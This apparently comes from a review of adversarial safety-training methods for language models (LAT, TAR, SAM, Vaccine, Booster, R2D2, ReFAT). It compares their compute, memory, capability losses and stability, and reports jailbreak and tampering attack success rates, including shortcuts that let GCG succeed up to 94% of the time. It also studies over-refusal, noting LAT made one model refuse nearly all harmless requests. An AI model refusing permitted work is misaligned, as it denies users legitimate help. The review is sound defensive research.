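An ordinary update takes one forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text, and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Perturbation methods repeat this pair before they update the weights. SAM and Vaccine each need two pairs. Booster needs three, one for a refusal gradient and then two for harmful gradients before and after the simulated step. Akram and colleagues estimate that combining Vaccine and Booster takes about four pairs.

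Latent adversarial training (LAT) needs more forward and backward passes than ordinary training because its adversary takes several gradient steps. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues counted nine times as many passes as in ordinary refusal training. TAR simulates a 64-step attack, then needs at least one forward and backward pass each for the tamper-resistance loss and the retention loss.

The table converts these counts into training time for a run of 1,000 updates, assuming that each pair takes two seconds.

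| Method | Pairs of passes per update | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 33 minutes |
| SAM or Vaccine | 2 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Booster | 3 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Vaccine and Booster | 4 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| LAT | 9 | 5 hours |
| TAR, one simulated attack per update | at least 66 | 37 hours |

Tamirisa and colleagues trained each TAR model for knowledge restriction with 750 updates, which required at least 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps. They trained the refusal version with only 100 updates, or at least 6,400 simulated steps, which may partly explain why it worked less well.

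Passes also differ in how much compute they take. For a model with N weights and a text of T tokens, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a forward pass takes about 2NT operations and a backward pass that computes gradients for all the weights takes about 4NT. LAT's adversary needs gradients only for the activations, so its backward pass takes at most 2NT and can stop at the layer under attack.

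With eight attack steps, each LAT update takes eleven forward and ten backward passes. On Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to 167 trillion operations for a 512-token example. Ordinary training takes about 25 trillion by the same formula, so LAT needs about seven times the arithmetic, although it makes ten or eleven times as many passes. The search for a perturbation accounts for roughly two thirds of LAT's arithmetic.

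### Why 700 times fewer passes saved only 36 times the GPU time

Pass counts are even more misleading for R2D2, which trains on adversarial text. Sheshadri and colleagues counted 9 times as many passes for LAT as for refusal training, and 6,558 times as many for R2D2. R2D2 therefore used about 730 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. On average, an R2D2 pass must have taken about a twentieth as much GPU time as a LAT pass.

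The main reason is probably batching. R2D2's search scores many candidate strings, and a GPU can process a large batch of them in little more time than it needs for one. LAT's attack steps have to run in sequence, because each starts from the result of the last. Most of R2D2's passes are also forward passes, which take less compute than backward passes. Yu and colleagues list 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for R2D2, compared with 11 of each for LAT. R2D2's use of eight GPUs, where the other methods used one, can't explain the gap, because GPU-hours count all eight.

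No training run in the Sheshadri experiments lasted 12 hours. R2D2 therefore used less than 96 GPU-hours, and LAT less than about three.

Reported compute savings also depend on which operations researchers count. Yu and colleagues say refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) takes 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, but that figure compares only forward passes. Including backward passes reduces it to about 1,000.

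### A large multiple of a small stage

If alignment takes up a share s of all training compute and a method multiplies its cost by m, total compute grows by a factor of

1 + s(m − 1)

The filtered models described earlier have 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens. For a model like these, an alignment stage of 10,000 examples with 512 tokens each adds about 5 million tokens, or 0.001% of the total. Multiplying that stage's compute by nine raises total training compute by less than 0.01%, and TAR's factor of 66 raises it by about 0.06%.

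Perturbation training adds more to total compute if alignment is a long stage. If alignment took 10% of all compute, multiplying that compute by nine would raise the total by 80%, while SAM would raise it by 10%. LAT therefore adds little compute only if developers use it briefly, near the end of training. Applying it throughout training, to catch deception early, would take far more.

Choosing the settings also takes compute. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a sweep to select the perturbation limit in every experiment, and trying ten limits requires ten training runs. Testing can take a lot of compute too. Yu and colleagues used only 400 harmful requests because attacks such as GCG and PAIR require so much of it.

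### Memory

SAM takes more time but hardly any more memory, because its two passes run one after the other and the second can reuse the first's memory. In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), SAM raised the time a small image transformer took for one pass through the data from 119 to 231 seconds, while peak memory stayed at about 8.5 gigabytes. The combination of Vaccine and Booster also needs little extra memory, because it restores the perturbed weights in place instead of keeping a second copy. Akram and colleagues ran all their experiments in about three hours on one A100 GPU.

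Some methods need extra copies of the weights. A KL penalty compares the model with a frozen original, and storing that original takes about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. TAR has to save the weights from before each simulated attack. It treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it doesn't have to keep the activations from all 64 steps, which would take far more memory.

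In tests by He and colleagues, full LAT on Qwen2.5-3B, a fairly small model, used a peak of 56.4 GB of GPU memory. A related method that perturbs the token embeddings still used 51.2 GB, although it trained less than 1% as many parameters. Training fewer parameters therefore does not save much memory by itself. This is probably because the backward pass still has to go through nearly the whole network to reach the trained parameters, so the GPU must keep the activations from every layer.

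### Cheaper versions and what they give up

#### Fewer layers or fewer perturbed steps

Cheng and colleagues' own method perturbs and updates a different selection of layers at each step, favouring those with large gradients. On Llama-3.2-3B, it computed gradients for only about 21% of the weights, which cut training time by 20.5% and memory by 7.6% compared with full SAM. These savings are much smaller than the 79% of gradients skipped, partly because the model still has to run forward through every layer. An alternative that perturbed all the weights, but only at a random half of the steps, saved 10% of the time and no memory.

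Neither shortcut reduced general ability. The average score over eight tests was 59.3% for full SAM, 59.4% for the layer method and 59.3% for random skipping. The average for ordinary training was 59.0%, so SAM does not always reduce capability.

The choice of layers did matter. When the researchers always picked the layers with the largest gradients in an image model, 137 of its 200 layers received no training in the first pass through the data, and the model failed to converge.

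These were general fine-tuning tests, so they don't show whether a version of SAM that uses less compute would protect refusal equally well. It may not, because perturbing more layers gave better protection in the unlearning experiments described earlier.

A more drastic shortcut is to perturb the weights using the previous step's gradient, so that each SAM step needs one forward-backward pass instead of two. Cheng and colleagues found that this did worse than two-pass SAM in all their fine-tuning experiments, and they suspect that the old gradient points in the wrong direction.

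ShaPO, the SAM-based preference method, uses the perturbed gradient at only one update in five, so it should take about 1.2 times as long as ordinary preference training. Yang and colleagues measured 1.3 times on the two smaller models, where training on two H100 GPUs rose from 16 to 21 minutes and from 18 to 24. But it rose from 46 to 89 minutes for LLaMA-3-8B and from 44 to 85 for Qwen2.5-7B, almost as much as with SAM at every update. Their published algorithm computes a perturbation at every update and then ignores it at four out of five, which would explain the near-doubling but not why the smaller models slowed down less. The version of ShaPO with a reward model took about ten minutes longer than the version without one on all four models.

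#### Low-rank defences and pruned attackers

He and colleagues reduced the compute LAT needs in two ways. They froze the model and trained only a small low-rank correction to its activations at one layer. They also searched for perturbations on a copy of the model with the least important quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then applied those perturbations to the full model.

This cut the arithmetic by an average of 29.6% across three models. On Qwen2.5-3B, the arithmetic fell by 41%, but a variant without the pruned copy took only 12.7% less time per step than LAT, partly because fixed overheads such as starting each GPU operation do not shrink with the arithmetic. Memory use fell much more, from 56.4 to 14.8 GB.

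The cheaper version was substantially less robust than full LAT. He and colleagues trained the models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and measured how often adversarial text at the end of a review changed the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 2% of the time against full LAT and 15% against the cheaper version. On Qwen2.5-3B, random strings succeeded 6% of the time against full LAT and 38% against the cheaper version. These models are classifiers, so the results do not directly show how refusals in open-ended conversation would be affected.

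Taking either shortcut further made the defence fail. Pruning half of those neurons instead of a quarter raised GCG's success rate on Pythia-1.4B from 33% to 89%, presumably because perturbations that caused errors in the pruned model no longer did so in the full one. Reducing the rank of the correction on Llama-3.1-8B from 64 to 4 raised the success rate from 15% to 94%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 98%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the failure.

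#### Using the refusal direction instead of a search

ReFAT avoids the search by removing the refusal direction, and recomputing that direction takes only a few extra forward passes. Yu and colleagues put the compute at 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update, the least of any of the activation methods. ReFAT performed well in the jailbreak comparisons described earlier, but it trains only against failures that the refusal direction captures.

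### Losses in general ability

Refusal training can make a model less capable even without perturbations, so the right baseline is a model trained on the same refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues made this comparison on Llama-3-8B using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The original model scored 63.8%, the model with refusal training scored 63.9%, and the model with both refusal training and LAT scored 61.3%. The standard error was 0.9 points, so the loss from LAT is probably real but small. Conversation quality fell from 0.836 after refusal training to 0.829 with LAT, a difference within the error.

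Yu and colleagues compared more methods on the same base model. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and XSTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 7.24 | 97.2% |
| Refusal training | 65.0% | 6.85 | 96.4% |
| R2D2 | 64.4% | 6.66 | 90.2% |
| Embedding perturbations | 65.0% | 6.94 | 96.6% |
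| LAT | 63.8% | 6.54 | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 65.2% | 6.98 | 97.6% |

Refusal training alone lowered MT-Bench by 0.39 points, more than half the drop with R2D2 or LAT. ReFAT scored slightly above refusal training on all three tests. LAT scored lowest on knowledge and conversation, but its model came from the earlier study and was trained on different data, so the perturbations may not explain the whole difference.

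TAR reduced capability much more than LAT did. On subjects unrelated to the restricted one, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7% for the biology model, from 68.2% to 56.5% for chemistry, and from 68.2% to 60.7% for cybersecurity. Since guessing scores 25%, TAR removed about a quarter of the models' advantage over guessing, compared with about 6% for LAT. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the refusal version largely keeps its general ability because its MT-Bench score of 6.3 still beats some fairly capable open models. That is a generous standard, since the model scored 8.1 before TAR. They leave a full study of the side effects to future work.

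### Refusing too much

The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. In the table, the model trained with LAT answered more of the harmless XSTest requests than the original model did. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that LAT did little to reduce compliance on their own set of harmless requests, which GPT-4 wrote in the style of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B answered 99.8% of them after LAT. Llama-2-7B answered 96.2% after LAT and 93.6% after refusal training alone, but the standard errors are too large to show that LAT helped.

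Yet in the personality-training studies described earlier, ordinary LAT made Qwen3-8B refuse nearly all of a set of harmless requests, and Llama-2-7B scored poorly on another such set. The requests may have been harder, since the original Qwen3-8B already refused about half of them. The training on harmless examples probably matters too, because a model that never sees harmless requests that look alarming isn't trained to tell them apart from harmful ones.

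Over-refusal also depends on the base model. The original Mistral-7B answered 92.4% of XSTest requests. That share fell to 88.4% after either refusal training or ReFAT, 83.6% with embedding perturbations and 80.0% with R2D2. These percentages come from only 100 requests, and ReFAT's training data included 150 others from the same collection, so over-refusal on unfamiliar requests may be worse.

Yang and colleagues infer from ShaPO's high win rates that it does not make models overly conservative. But those win rates come from a safety dataset on which safer answers score higher, so a model that refused too much could still do well. Supporting the claim would require a test on harmless requests.

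### Unstable training

Sheshadri and colleagues tried combining LAT with R2D2 but gave up when training became unstable. Yu and colleagues left R2D2 out of their Gemma-7B experiments after running into instability and memory problems. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that LAT was more stable and had fewer side effects when they mixed in training on harmless conversations or added a KL penalty.

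Results can also vary between runs that finish normally. Akram and colleagues trained two models with Vaccine and Booster combined, using identical settings. After the same attack, one refused two of ten harmful prompts and the other refused four. Some of that difference comes from random sampling of the answers, but a developer who trains a single model can't assume it will match a published result.

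### Learning harmless tasks later

A company that sells fine-tuning needs its models to keep learning whatever customers want to teach them. In the economics test described earlier, TAR's biology model gained five points from harmless fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but the test covers only one subject, and the model started well below the original.

Akram and colleagues measured how much safety survived but not whether a customer's own task would still work, because their simulated customer data contained only harmful examples.

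Measuring only final accuracy could miss some of the loss of usefulness, because a defence might slow learning without preventing it. A better test would be to fine-tune the defended and undefended models on the same harmless tasks and count the steps each needs to reach the same score. The tasks should include subjects close to the restricted one, such as ordinary biology when the defence restricts hazardous biology, because the defence is most likely to interfere there.

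### How the radius and loss weights set the trade-off

Some over-refusal follows directly from the size of the perturbation. Suppose a model scores requests by apparent danger, with an ordinary question at 0, a harmless question about poisons at 5 and a harmful request at 10. If an adversary can lower the harmful request's score by up to 4, the model has to refuse everything from 6 upwards, but it can still answer the question about poisons. If the adversary can lower the score by 6, the model has to refuse everything from 4 upwards, including the question about poisons. A real model can avoid this if it finds another way to tell the two requests apart, but a larger perturbation leaves it fewer ways to do so.

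The weights on the losses create a similar trade-off. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with a robustness loss of (θ − 1)² and a usefulness loss of θ². If the robustness loss has weight λ and the usefulness loss has weight 1, the total is lowest at θ = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, both losses are 0.25. Raising λ to 4 cuts the robustness loss to 0.04 but raises the usefulness loss to 0.64. For biology and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the tamper-resistance loss four times the weight of the retention loss. Because the two losses are on different scales, this ratio doesn't measure how heavily TAR favours robustness, but lowering it should recover some general ability and reduce tamper resistance.

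Each method can therefore produce a range of models, and comparing one model from each can be misleading. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR gives far more tamper resistance than other methods at similar levels of general ability. But TAR lost an average of 10.6 points on unrelated subjects, while the other methods lost at most about two. Some of them might have resisted attacks better if their developers had accepted a ten-point loss. This probably doesn't account for all of TAR's advantage, which is large, but the published averages don't show how much would remain if the losses were equal.

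The same problem affects the choice between LAT and ReFAT on Llama-3-8B, where Yu and colleagues found that LAT resisted GCG better and ReFAT scored higher on MMLU. To compare them fairly, researchers would train models with each method on the same data at several radii and loss weights, then plot attack success against general ability and over-refusal. One method is clearly better only if it has a lower attack success rate at every level of usefulness that a developer would accept. With a smaller budget, researchers could tune both methods to the same MMLU score and over-refusal rate before running the attacks. That would also stop a badly weakened model, such as the VAA version of Zephyr, from looking safe partly because it can no longer give useful answers.
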